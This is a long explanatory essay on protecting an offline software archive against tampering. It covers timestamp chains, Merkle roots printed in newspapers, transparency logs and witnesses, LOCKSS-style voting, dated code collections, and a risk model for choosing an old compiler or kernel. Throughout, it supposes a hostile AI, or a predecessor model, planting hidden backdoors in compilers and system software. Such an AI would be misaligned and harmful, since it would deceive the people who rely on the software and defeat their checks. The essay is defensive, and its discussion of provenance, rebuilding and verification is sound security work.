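A timestamp is evidence that a given digest existed no later than a given time. In the simplest kind, a service receives only the digest, not the document, adds the date and signs both. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, pointed out that nothing stops a dishonest service from colluding with a client to sign a false date. Buldas, Laud and colleagues note in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes* that anyone who steals the service's key can also sign false dates, which makes all the service's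 old timestamps doubtful.

Haber and Stornetta's solution was to link each timestamp to the one before it. When customer idₙ submits the digest yₙ at time tₙ, the service signs a certificate (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ). The last item is the link:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Suppose the sealer of archive number 7 makes request 500 to a timestamping service on 1 March 2026. The sealer's certificate contains the digest from request 499, and certificate 501 will contain the sealer's digest. The service also tells the sealer who made request 501, so anyone who doubts the date can ask that customer for their certificate, then ask customer 502, and so on.

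Suppose a thief steals the signing key in August, makes a new archive dated 1 March and bribes the service to confirm the date. The service can't backdate the archive, because the new digest would have to appear in certificate 501, which a stranger has had since March. It also can't give a certificate a future date, because it would need digests from requests nobody has made yet.

Haber and Stornetta found one remaining way for the service to cheat, by inventing a chain long enough to exhaust the doubter. The service could make up customers 501 to 5,000 and pose as each of them when the doubter calls. This fails if the doubter reaches one honest customer whose certificate doesn't fit the chain.

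They also proposed a method without a central service. The digest goes into a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input, and the output determines which k people must sign the digest and the date. A forger can't choose the signers, so they have to keep making small changes to the archive until its digest happens to select only people who will lie. If half the members are dishonest and k is 80, this takes about 2^80 attempts on average. If 90 percent are dishonest, k must be about 530 to make forgery equally hard. Whoever opens the archive can check the signatures offline with a saved directory of the members' keys, although the signatures weaken with age like any others.

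### Four documents and a newspaper

Following a chain of certificates can take a long time. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, shortened the work with a Merkle tree. Suppose four people submit digests on the same day: y₁ for the signed manifest of archive number 7, y₂ for a patent application, y₃ for a company's accounts and y₄ for a photograph. The service computes

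- u = H(y₁ ‖ y₂) and v = H(y₃ ‖ y₄)
- root = H(u ‖ v)

and publishes the root. The sealer keeps y₂ and v, with a note of the side on which each one goes. In August the opener computes y₁ from the disc and uses y₂ and v to recompute the root, just as for a single file in an archive. If the result equals the published root, the signed manifest existed when the root came out. The opener doesn't need to see the other three documents.

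Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a daily root in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm. The company Surety began using these ideas in 1995. Its service also hashes each new root together with the previous published value, so the printed digests form a chain. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts has photographs from 2018 of Haber holding the New York Times with the current digest circled.

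This method suits an offline archive well. The sealer can put y₂ and v on the disc, because a forger can't find values that connect a different manifest to the printed root without breaking the hash function. Only the root has to come from outside. The opener should look it up in a library, preferably two, and ignore any clipping in the safe.

Instead of trusting the service's key, the person opening the archive has to trust that the newspaper printed the same digest in every copy and that nobody has replaced the copies since. A service can also refuse to timestamp someone's document. The printed root identifies no one, since anybody can submit a digest, including the thief, so an archive forged in August can have a genuine timestamp from August.

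### Latest and earliest dates

A timestamp gives only the latest date on which the manifest could have been created. If the root appeared on 2 March 2026, the manifest existed by then, but it could already have been ten years old. To prove an earliest date, the archive has to contain something that nobody could have known before that date. Kidnappers do this when they photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper.

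The sealer can combine both methods by copying the root from the 28 February newspaper into the manifest, signing the manifest on 1 March, and having the signature timestamped in time for the 2 March newspaper. The signing must have happened between 28 February and 2 March. Buldas and colleagues describe a version in which the signer first timestamps a random number and then includes that timestamp in the document.

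Neither date is enough on its own. A thief who uses the stolen key in August can copy February's root from a library into a new manifest, but can't get a March timestamp for it. A sealer who signed a manifest in 2024 could have it timestamped in March 2026, but it couldn't contain the February 2026 root. The root also has to be unpredictable. If the service had only one customer that day, that customer could have worked out the root in advance.

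These dates apply to the signing, and the files may be much older. Haber and Stornetta warn that if time passes between making a document and timestamping it, the timestamp is evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document. Someone opening the archive who fears a backdoor from November 2025 cares most about the latest date each program could have been made, which is the basis for using dated software collections.

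### Renewing a timestamp

A timestamp can also keep a signature useful after its scheme has failed. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, recommend timestamping a signature immediately after making it. For archive number 7 this could work as follows:

1. In March 2026 the sealer signs the manifest m with ECDSA on the curve P-256, giving the signature s. A service timestamps the pair (m, s), and the sealer stores the certificate c on the disc.
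2. In 2036 someone publishes a practical attack on P-256. Anyone can now work out the sealer's private key and sign a manifest dated 2026.
3. In 2037 the opener uses c and an old newspaper to confirm that s existed in March 2026, when nobody could forge it. A forger who started in 2036 can't get a timestamp from before then.

The argument depends on nobody having had a secret attack in March 2026. The warnings about P-256 that December make this less certain.

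A broken hash function does more damage, because it casts doubt on every timestamp already made with it. Haber and Stornetta point out that bank transfers, by contrast, remain valid even if the function used to authenticate them later fails. The remedy is to renew timestamps before the hash function fails. Suppose cryptographers begin to worry about SHA-256 in 2040, and in 2041 someone submits the files, m, s and c to a service that uses a new hash function and receives a new certificate, c′. When SHA-256 fails in 2045, c′ still shows that c existed in 2041, when it could only have come from the proper procedure. The March 2026 date on c therefore remains good evidence.

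In 1991, Haber and Stornetta suggested renewing only the certificate, c, a mistake that Bayer and colleagues later corrected. The old certificate contains a digest of the document, and once people can make two documents with the same digest, the certificate no longer shows which one the service timestamped. The new timestamp therefore has to cover the document as well. For an archive, it has to cover every file, because the manifest identifies the files only by their SHA-256 digests.

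Renewal doesn't require the sealer's private key, so a library with a copy of the disc can do it long after the sealer has gone. But it has to happen in time, and a timestamp from 2046 would be too late to save c. An attacker who breaks a hash function may keep quiet about it, so it's better to renew early than to wait for an announcement.

### Two different archives with the same number

Suppose a dishonest sealer makes two archives in March, both numbered 7. Headquarters gets a clean one and the branch office gets one with a backdoor. Both have genuine signatures and timestamps. Showing different archives to different people as if they were the same is called equivocation. The two offices would discover it if they compared digests over the phone, but strangers who receive the same software rarely do this.

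A transparency log lets them do so indirectly. It is a public append-only list of digests or signatures that outsiders can check for consistency. If each office accepts only an archive that appears in the log, a sealer who gives them different versions of archive number 7 must log both digests or have one office reject its disc. If both are logged, anyone who reads the log can see two entries for that number. Google runs a log like this for Go packages, and Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* notes that anybody can check that no version of a package has two digests.

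The entries are the leaves of a Merkle tree. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree, and works like the newspaper example. A consistency proof shows that a larger tree still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose a log had four entries and the root A, and now has eight. The new root should be H(A ‖ z), where z is the digest at the top of the four new entries. The operator sends z, and anyone who saved A can compute H(A ‖ z) and compare it with the new root. If the operator had changed an old entry, the two would not match. Other sizes take a few more digests, but even a huge log needs only a few dozen.

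However, the operator can show one log to headquarters and another to the branch office. Each log grows properly and gives valid proofs. To prevent this, independent witnesses sign the log's root. Valsorda explains in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that a witness stores only the latest root it has seen and signs a new one after checking a consistency proof. An honest witness that has signed a root from one log will therefore refuse a conflicting root from the other. This takes so little work that volunteers can run witnesses.

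If people require too few witness signatures, a dishonest operator can show them different logs. When everyone requires signatures from two of three witnesses, any two pairs share at least one witness, so the operator needs at least one witness to sign both logs. If people require only three of ten, the operator could show one log to three witnesses and the other to the remaining seven. Valsorda's remedy is to give the people who monitor the log at least eight of the ten signatures, since any eight witnesses must include at least one of any three.

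The independence of witnesses matters as much as their number. Valsorda's demonstration is a server for looking up people's encryption keys. Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the log and one of its three witnesses, and a root needs only two witness signatures. Geomys could therefore sign two conflicting roots and get the second signature for each from a different honest witness. A sealer who wants to convince a sceptical opener should use witnesses who are independent of both the sealer and the log's operator.

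### Certificate Transparency and Sigstore in 2026

Certificate Transparency, the largest system of this kind, records the certificates that authorities issue to websites. In December 2026, ctlogs.dev's search service, *Certificate Transparency Search*, covered 84 active logs and 115 archived or read-only ones. Before accepting a certificate, a browser usually requires signed promises from two logs to include it.

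The system has limited protection against equivocation. In *CTng*, Kong, James and colleagues (2026) counted six log operators and 13 organisations that monitor the logs, but found no mechanism for checking that a log shows everyone the same entries. Researchers have proposed ways for browsers and monitors to compare what they see, but nobody has deployed them. Requiring two logs helps because both would have to misbehave, but the certificate's issuer chooses which logs to use.

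The logs are still useful for finding unauthorised certificates, even though they don't prevent anyone from issuing them. In October 2026, Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* described attacks on website names under the country codes of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, which led to unauthorised certificates. By searching the logs, Chrome's staff found and blocked certificates for other victims.

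Chrome plans a stricter design for 2027, in which the certificate itself contains an inclusion proof. The certificate will also need a signature from a mirror of the log. An organisation other than the issuer must run that mirror, according to DeBlasio (2026) in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*.

Sigstore's log, Rekor, is closer to what a sealer needs, because it records signatures on software. In October 2025, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* (2025) announced a second version and said Sigstore would soon build witnesses into it. In 2026 Sigstore decided to keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future", partly because the move to post-quantum cryptography will force another disruptive change. Projects can choose version 2, but it no longer supplies signed timestamps, so signers get them from a separate service, and the opener has to trust that service's key.

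A log also needs people to check it. If a thief signs a program with a stolen identity, Rekor records the signature like any other. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that alerts software maintainers when someone uses their identity. A sealer could use such a tool to discover a theft within hours. The opener can't tell from an inclusion proof whether anyone was monitoring the log.

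### A log state saved by someone else

The sealer can put an inclusion proof on the disc, and Sigstore recommends storing such proofs next to the software. Checking one takes no network connection, so Valsorda compares it to checking an ordinary signature. But a thief who forges an archive can also forge a log and its witnesses. The opener therefore needs to get the real keys of the log and its witnesses, and the number of signatures to require, from outside the disc.

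With those keys, the opener can confirm that archive number 7 was in the log when the witnesses signed. They can't tell from the proof whether the log now lists archive number 8, a second archive number 7 or a warning from the sealer. To find out, they need a later copy of the log, which they can't download after the networks have failed.

The opener needs a copy of the log that someone else saved. For example, a colleague in another city might copy the log's entries on 1 August 2026, along with a root signed by the witnesses. The opener can recompute the root from the entries, so the colleague can't leave one out unnoticed. The opener can then detect a rollback to any archive that a newer one had replaced by 1 August, but not to one replaced later. If the log is very large, the colleague might save only the entries about this sealer, but then the opener has to trust the colleague's search,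 because an ordinary log can't prove that a search returned every match.

Even with working networks, old logs don't stay online forever. Let's Encrypt scheduled its older logs to shut down on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Google switched off its copies of old logs in January, and Boneff (2026), in *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*, directs people to the Internet Archive instead. Anyone who opens the software archive in 2036 will depend on whoever kept the log data.

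### Libraries that vote

LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system from Stanford, protects online journals the way libraries have long protected books, by keeping many copies in different places. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes how it works. Each library keeps its own copy, and from time to time its computer asks a random sample of other libraries to compute a fresh digest of theirs. If nearly all the digests match its own, it does nothing. If nearly all differ, it fetches a replacement from one of the libraries that disagreed and compares the digests again. If the result is unclear, it alerts a person.

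LOCKSS doesn't depend on a long-lived private key, which could leak over the decades, or on a master list of correct digests, which an attacker could alter. It also limits how fast anything can change, so people have time to notice an attack. In the researchers' simulations, an attacker who suddenly took over one-third of the libraries increased a reader's chance of seeing a damaged copy by at most 3.5 percentage points.

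An opener can hold a similar vote without a network by collecting discs from several places and comparing them, or by phoning the other sites and asking for the manifest's digest. Reading out 64 hexadecimal digits takes about a minute. Organisations can also print the digest in an annual report or post it to their branches in a letter. Printed digests are cheap and hard to alter everywhere at once, but they can't be used to repair a damaged disc the way a good copy can.

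LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* criticises archives that nobody opens until an emergency, because nobody knows whether their contents are still intact. This is a fair objection to a disc in a safe. Maniatis and colleagues considered write-once media at least as unreliable as hard disks, and most of the errors in their own system came from the recordable CDs that held its software. But a hostile AI could reach a copy that is always online. A reasonable compromise is to check each disc once a year on an offline computer, at a different time from the others, so that one bad computer or careless visit can't ruin them all.

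### Seven copies and one common cause

Suppose seven sites hold copies of archive number 7, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of corrupting each one, independently of the others. In the worst case, all the corrupted copies are identical. An opener who trusts the majority is fooled if at least four are corrupt. The chance of exactly k corrupt copies is C(7, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(7−k), where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of seven. For four, five, six and seven copies this gives

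0.00255 + 0.00017 + 0.000006 + 0.0000001 ≈ 0.0027

or about 0.3 percent, far better than the 10 percent risk with a single copy.

Now add a 5 percent chance that one cause corrupts all seven together. For example, every site may use the same flawed software. The chance of a corrupt majority becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.053

or about 5 percent. Adding copies hardly helps. With 21 copies, the independent risk falls to roughly one in 700,000, but the total is still 5 percent. Reducing the common risk from 5 percent to 1 percent would bring the total for seven copies down to about 1.3 percent. LOCKSS makes the same point when it warns that a single piece of software, hardware platform, organisation or team can threaten every copy at once.

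The opener could instead require all seven copies to agree. If the corruptions are independent, an attacker then succeeds only by corrupting all seven, which has a chance of one in 10 million. But at least one copy is corrupt 52 percent of the time, and the opener would then need a way to settle the disagreement. The 5 percent common risk remains, because copies corrupted by the same cause would still agree with each other.

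If all seven discs are copied from one master disc, they will share any fault in it. Their agreement shows only that nobody has altered them since. Maniatis and colleagues emphasize that libraries obtained the journals independently. Sealers can do something similar by having seven people download the compiler separately, through different networks and in different weeks. This would expose an attacker who sent a special version to one of them.

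### Honest witnesses to a backdoor

Suppose all of these witnesses are honest, and the compiler on archive number 7 has had a backdoor since November 2025. The newspaper shows that the signed manifest, which includes the backdoored compiler's digest, existed by 2 March 2026. The log includes the archive, and its witnesses have all seen the same log. Seven people downloaded the compiler separately and got identical files, because the developers' website served everyone the same backdoored version. The opener now has excellent evidence of the archive's date and identity, and that copies everywhere are the same, but no evidence that the compiler is harmless.

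Transparency.dev distinguishes checking that a log's operator behaves correctly from checking that the entries are safe to rely on, and warns, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." Who can recognise a lie depends on what the entry records. If it links a program to its source code and build tools, anyone can rebuild the program and compare. If it records only who signed, the owner of that identity has to notice a signature they didn't make. That check wouldn't have exposed the xz backdoor, because Jia Tan really did sign the release files. But after Freund found the backdoor, a public log of archive manifests would have helped people find every archive that contained it.

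## Software from before the suspected attacker

Witnesses can't tell the opener whether a compiler is harmless, but they can help establish how old it is. That matters if the suspected attacker is new. An AI system that first ran in 2025 can't have tampered with a disc that has been on a library shelf since 2015. The argument goes like this:

1. An AI system can't have altered a copy that took its final form before that system, or any predecessor serving the same ends, could act.
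2. This copy took its final form before then.
3. So that system did not plant a backdoor in it.

The opener needs a date for the attacker and a date for the copy, but doesn't have to read any code or judge whether the sealer was honest. The copy's date is its vintage, the date by which this version of the program is known to have existed in its present form.

The first premise rests on the fact that nothing can act before it exists, and it covers only the stored copy. A hostile AI that controls the computer reading the disc can still change the compiler as it loads into memory. The premise mentions predecessors because an earlier model could have planted a backdoor for its successors to use. If a model did this in 2023, a copy from 2024 could contain the backdoor even if the suspected system first ran in 2025. Anyone opening the archive who doesn't know which earlier systems shared the attacker's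 aims should choose an earlier date.

### Dated collections

The date inside a file is weak evidence for the second premise because a forger can set it to anything. Better evidence would show when somebody outside the attacker's reach took the copy and what has protected it since.

GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, copied its active public projects on 2 February 2020 to store them in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. The 21 terabytes of data fill 186 reels of film, according to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*. Writing the film took months, and the reels reached the vault on 8 July, as Arctic World Archive's *GitHub open source code now stored forever* confirms. Until then, GitHub, the film company Piql or an intruder at either could have changed the data, so it is safer to date the copy to July 2020. Since then, a forger would have had to replace film in a sealed chamber inside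 a mountain. GitHub added more material in September 2022, according to its *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* (2022), so anyone opening the archive should check which reel they are getting.

The vault holds mostly source code. It has only the latest version of each project's main branch, and for less popular projects GitHub left out compiled files larger than 100 kilobytes. Someone who wants a ready-made compiler from 2020 may not find one there. If the vault's staff scan the film and send the result over a network, an attacker could change it on the way.

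Software Heritage collects source code continuously and had more than 27 billion files by December 2025, according to its *Activity Report 2025*. The dates it keeps in a project's development history come from the project itself, so a developer can make them up. Software Heritage also records when its own crawler visited the project. If a version dated 2015 first appears in a visit from 2026, the opener has only the developer's word for the earlier date.

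Software Heritage's identifiers cover files, folders, versions and snapshots of whole projects, but not the records of when the archive visited each project. Someone who controlled the database could therefore change the date of a visit without changing any identifier. Institutions in Italy and Greece keep full copies of the archive, which makes it harder to lose or alter. But the Greek copy dates from 2025, so it can't independently confirm what the archive held in 2020. A printed journal would be better evidence. Software Heritage advises researchers to print the identifier of their source code in their articles, and an attacker can't easily change the copies of a 2019 journal in a hundred libraries.

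Debian's snapshot archive is more useful for rebuilding a computer because it includes compiled programs. It has almost all of Debian's main and security packages since March 2005, according to Debian's *New archive snapshot service available*. A user can get the whole system as it was on, say, 4 October 2009 at 11:18. The archive has a few gaps, such as 4 to 8 September 2019, when a very long file name broke the import.

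This archive is on networked servers, so its administrators or an intruder could alter it. Debian's *Older News* explains that each file's name is its SHA-1 digest, while a separate database records which package and date it belongs to. An intruder could edit the database to put a new file under an old date. Debian's signed package lists from that date should expose the change, but *Recreating history of a package* (Hutchings, 2019) quotes Peter Green's warning that the older lists have only 1,024-bit signatures or none. A copy downloaded years ago and kept offline is much better evidence than a fresh download.

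Pressed discs are the hardest to alter. A factory stamps the data into a CD-ROM or DVD-ROM, so an attacker can't rewrite it and has to swap the whole disc. A library's purchase records can show when its copy arrived. To fool an opener who compares discs from three libraries, a forger would have to manufacture convincing fakes and plant one in each. The discs decay because oxygen dulls their aluminium layer. *How Long Can You Store CDs and DVDs and Use Them Again?* gives estimates of 20 to 100 years for pressed discs, so some from 2000 may already be unreadable.

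NIST's National Software Reference Library buys software, keeps the original discs in an evidence locker and publishes digests of their files. It doesn't lend the discs, but NIST's *NSRL Frequently Asked Questions* recommends looking for copies in used bookshops and at swap meets. An opener could buy a 2012 disc second-hand and compare its files with a list of NIST's digests saved before the attack. The digests include MD5 and SHA-1, which both have known collisions, but those don't help a forger make a file with the same digest as a program someone else wrote. NIST calls these files "known" rather than "known good" because it checks where they came from, not whether they are safe.

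### When could the attacker first act?

To plant a backdoor, an AI has to write working code, get it into a program people use, and hide the backdoor. AI systems have gained these abilities gradually, so no single day separates software that an AI could have altered from software that it couldn't.

In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as programmers type. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By 2026 AI was also changing the basic software that an archive is likely to contain. In January the maintainers of OpenSSL released fixes for twelve flaws that an AI tool had found, and the tool had suggested some of the fixes, according to TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem*. In October an OpenAI system found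 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could exploit, and wrote a patch for each one.

These figures measure an AI's opportunity to insert backdoors. An AI that writes a quarter of a company's code isn't necessarily putting backdoors in any of it, and most of that code is probably harmless. Tests of attacking skill are better evidence of what an AI could have done. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers asked two of the company's models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, produced 181 working attacks.

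If a leading model was that weak in early 2026, it seems very unlikely that an AI planted a sophisticated backdoor in 2020, and unlikely even in 2024. But an AI that is already writing part of a program may find it easier to add a backdoor than to break into a finished program, and companies may have stronger models that they haven't released.

Three possible cut-offs compare as follows:

- **2015** leaves the widest margin. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out in 2017. But the opener gives up eleven years of repairs and support for newer hardware.
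- **2020** is almost as safe from AI. Tools for completing code existed, but they were very limited, and the Arctic vault provides a well-dated copy of a great deal of source code.
- **2024** gives the opener fairly modern software. Programmers were already using AI assistants, though, so the opener has to argue that those systems were too weak or had other aims. Some copies from early 2024 also contain the xz backdoor.

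For most purposes, 2020 seems the best of the three dates, because going back to 2015 removes little more of the risk from AI and adds years of unrepaired flaws. The person opening the archive can also choose a different date for each program, such as an older compiler and a newer kernel.

### What an old copy can still contain

An early date rules out only the suspected attacker as the source of a backdoor. People were planting backdoors long before AI could write code, and Thompson's subverted compiler, from about 1975, would pass any of these cut-offs. Old compilers can also contain unexpected features that their makers added openly or half-openly. Wheeler mentions that in 2016 people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled. A hostile AI could also find and use an old backdoor that someone else had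 planted.

Ordinary mistakes are a bigger problem, because AI has become very good at finding them. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature that lets a computer report which parts of a transmission have arrived. The code checks the end of a reported range but not the start. It also compares two 32-bit numbers by subtracting one from the other, which gives the wrong order if they are about 2^31 apart. An attacker could choose a start that far from the expected numbers, making the system treat it as both too low and too high, write to an invalid address and crash.

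Finding this flaw and several dozen others took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Niels Provos, who wrote the code as a doctoral student, checked and found the mistake was his, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*. So the flaw was an accident, and the code was old enough to meet any of the cut-offs.

An older copy is sometimes safer. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A programmer made the underlying mistake in 2003, but it was harmless until somebody reorganised the code in 2010, so a copy from 2009 doesn't have the vulnerability. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* describes a flaw in the web server NGINX that first appeared in a 2015 release. Earlier versions don't have it.

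Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of serious flaws, many of them ten or twenty years old. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89 percent of them. In April 2026, more than 99 percent of the flaws that the researchers had found were still unpatched.

Each of the 948 kernel flaws OpenAI found lets an ordinary user take full control of the computer. Finding and exploiting them cost about $1,279 each, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). OpenAI searched the latest kernel, so an opener can't tell from this result how many of the flaws were already there in 2015. A smaller search by Microsoft is more helpful. ITPro reports that it found 59 flaws in parts of the Linux kernel, with an average age of more than eight years, including three that were more than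 20 years old.

Linux developers now fix nearly 2,000 vulnerabilities per kernel release, after several years at about 500, according to TechSpot (2026). Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* points out that people are finding more flaws, but not necessarily introducing more. An attacker can learn more every month about how to break into the old kernel in the safe, even though the kernel hasn't changed.

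### Patching with new code

Suppose the opener chooses a kernel from February 2020. Developers have fixed many of its flaws, but most of the fixes date from after the cut-off, and AI may have written some of them. Attackers can exploit the flaws if the opener leaves these fixes out, but installing them adds code that the argument from vintage doesn't cover.

AI's part in this work is growing quickly. In June 2026 OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits began helping open-source projects find and repair flaws. They submitted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI called automatic patch writing "essential" in November. OpenAI's researchers still review every kernel patch before sending it to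 the maintainers, but the opener has to trust that review.

Waiting makes the unpatched copy more dangerous, because once a fix comes out, an attacker can compare the old and new versions and see which few lines changed. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) notes that working backward from a patch takes much less work than finding the flaw from scratch. An attacker doesn't need the best AI model to do it.

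Some old software has no fix to install. In October 2026 the PHP Foundation repaired two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, but not in version 8.1 or anything older. Version 8.1 came out in November 2021, so the opener would have an unsupported version under either the 2015 or the 2020 cut-off. The repair took two months and needed major changes to PHP's core, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Other products no longer have a vendor to fix them. The security company Forescout used AI to find 66 unknown flaws in networking software used in industrial, medical and other devices, and Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports that this is the case for some of the affected products.

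One answer is to accept only patches small enough for a person to read. Adding a missing check on one number might take a single line, which a programmer can understand without trusting whoever wrote it. A major change to PHP's core is much harder to review this way. Patches written for current software may also need adapting to a kernel from 2020, and few people will have tested the adapted version.

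Removing code is often better than repairing it. If the opener doesn't need networking, they can build the old kernel without it, and the flaws in that part no longer matter. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument after using Claude to study 25 open-source projects. Exposing less code lowers the risk from all its unknown flaws at once. After Anthropic's report, OpenSSH's developers made about 20 percent of its code unreachable to people who haven't logged in. Removing code can also remove a safety check, so somebody still has to review the change, but there is usually much less to read.

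### Old machines for rebuilding only

The opener can also avoid most of these flaws by keeping the old software away from attackers. They can install it on an isolated computer, use it only to compile newer source code, and then run the new programs elsewhere. The OpenBSD flaw is harmless on a computer with no network connection. OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine.

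The remaining danger is the source code. An attacker who knows about a flaw in the old compiler, or in the program that unpacks the files, could prepare a source file that exploits it. The opener should therefore unpack the files on a separate machine and erase the rebuilding machine after each job. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recommends rebuilding such machines from trustworthy media and running only what the test needs on them.

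Rebuilding with old tools removes a backdoor that exists only in the newer compiled programs, but not one in the newer source code.

An old compiler may also be unable to compile the new source code, because programming languages gain features over time. The opener then has to build one or more intermediate versions, and some of those will date from after the cut-off. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack that takes advantage of such a sequence:

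1. Version 1 of a compiler is clean.
2. An attacker adds a self-copying backdoor to the source code of version 2, and somebody builds it.
3. The attacker deletes the backdoor from the source code of version 3. But people build version 3 with version 2, which puts the backdoor back.

A reviewer who reads only the first and last versions will find nothing, so someone has to examine the changes in every version or check each version with an independent compiler.

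### An old compiler as the independent one

Diverse double-compiling needs a second compiler that doesn't share the suspect compiler's backdoor. Wheeler argues for an old one, because a compiler that came out long before the suspect one and shares no code with it is very unlikely to contain instructions for recognising a program that nobody had written yet. A newer compiler gives less confidence, because its maker could have included attacks on many older ones.

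Wheeler's dissertation discusses a possible exception. Someone who controls the newer compiler's source code could write it to trigger a backdoor in the old compiler. They would have to know about that backdoor, and its effect on a different compiler would have to be useful to them. A hostile AI might search old compilers for such an opportunity, but it would need a lot of luck.

An old compiler is good evidence only if the tester can show that it is old, so Wheeler warns against simply downloading one. He recommends using protected original discs and comparing them with copies that other people have kept separately. An earlier version of the suspect compiler is a weaker choice than an unrelated compiler, because both versions could have inherited a backdoor from the same ancestor. Ideally, the unrelated compiler should never have been built with any version of the suspect one.

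Old compilers can cause false alarms too. When Wheeler tested the Tiny C Compiler, the results didn't match at first, although there was no attacker. The compiler mishandled certain 8-bit numbers, so when it compiled itself it produced slightly longer instructions than it should have. Wheeler had to track down that mistake and another one before the results matched. Newer compilers can also reject old source code. A later version of GCC rejected part of the Tiny C Compiler because it made checks that earlier versions didn't.

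An opener with enough time could use three unrelated compilers, perhaps one from 2012, one from 2019 and one from 2026. A new AI would find it especially hard to get a matching backdoor into the 2012 compiler, and the 2026 one guards against a backdoor that people planted in older software.

### Old software on new hardware

A kernel from 2015 lacks drivers for many later storage devices, network cards and graphics chips. It may start on a new computer and then fail to find the disk. Many new computers also have no optical drive, and an external one has its own firmware.

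The simplest solution is to keep a computer from the same period. Its processor, unlike a new one, may also predate the attacker. But batteries and disks wear out, and an attacker may have changed the firmware if the computer was online after the cut-off. The sealer would do well to store two such computers in separate places and start each once a year.

The alternative is an emulator, a program that imitates an older computer. Cox used one to run Thompson's compiler, and NIST can run the old disk images in its library on virtual machines, according to ExecutiveGov. The emulator handles every instruction of the old software, so a malicious emulator could alter the compiler's output without changing the compiler. Since the emulator and the system it runs on are usually new, the opener is trusting recent software again. Wheeler thinks attackers would often find this hard to exploit, especially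 if the emulator is written for the test, because they might have to prepare the attack before the emulator exists. The opener can also run the same job on two unrelated emulators and compare the results.

### Choosing a copy

Suppose an opener has to choose between copies from 2015, 2020, 2024 and 2026. All the numbers here are invented. Each copy has a 1 percent chance of containing a backdoor planted by people. The possibility that AI planted one adds nothing to that chance for the 2015 copy, 0.1 percentage points for the 2020 copy, 2 for the 2024 copy and 15 for the 2026 copy. The older copies have more serious flaws that the opener can't patch.

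Write b for the chance of a backdoor, n for the number of unpatched flaws, and e for the chance that an attacker succeeds with any particular flaw. If these are all independent, the chance of harm is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − e)^n

Let e be 1 in 100,000 on an isolated computer that only compiles programs, and 1 in 1,000 on a server connected to the internet.

| Copy from | Chance of a backdoor | Unpatched serious flaws | Chance of harm, isolated | Chance of harm, online |
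|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1% | 600 | 1.6% | 45.7% |
| 2020 | 1.1% | 400 | 1.5% | 33.7% |
| 2024 | 3% | 150 | 3.1% | 16.5% |
| 2026 | 16% | 20 | 16.0% | 17.7% |

The 2020 copy is slightly better than the 2015 copy on the isolated computer, and far better than the newest. The old copies are the worst choices on the server, where the 2024 and 2026 copies differ little. If the 2026 copy had only a 6 percent chance of a backdoor, its risk on the server would fall to about 8 percent, making it the best choice. The server figures are especially rough, because an attacker who can exploit one flaw can probably exploit others too.

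The opener doesn't have to use the same copy for both jobs. Suppose that, of the 16 percent chance of a backdoor in the 2026 software, 10 points are for backdoors only in the compiled programs and 6 are for backdoors in the source code. The opener compiles the 2026 source code on an isolated computer with the 2020 tools, which removes the 10 points but adds the 1.5 percent risk from the old copy. The chance of harm on the server is then

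1 − 0.985 × 0.94 × 0.98 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent, compared with 16.5 percent for the best single copy. If people also read the new source code and catch half the backdoors in it, the risk falls to about 6 percent.
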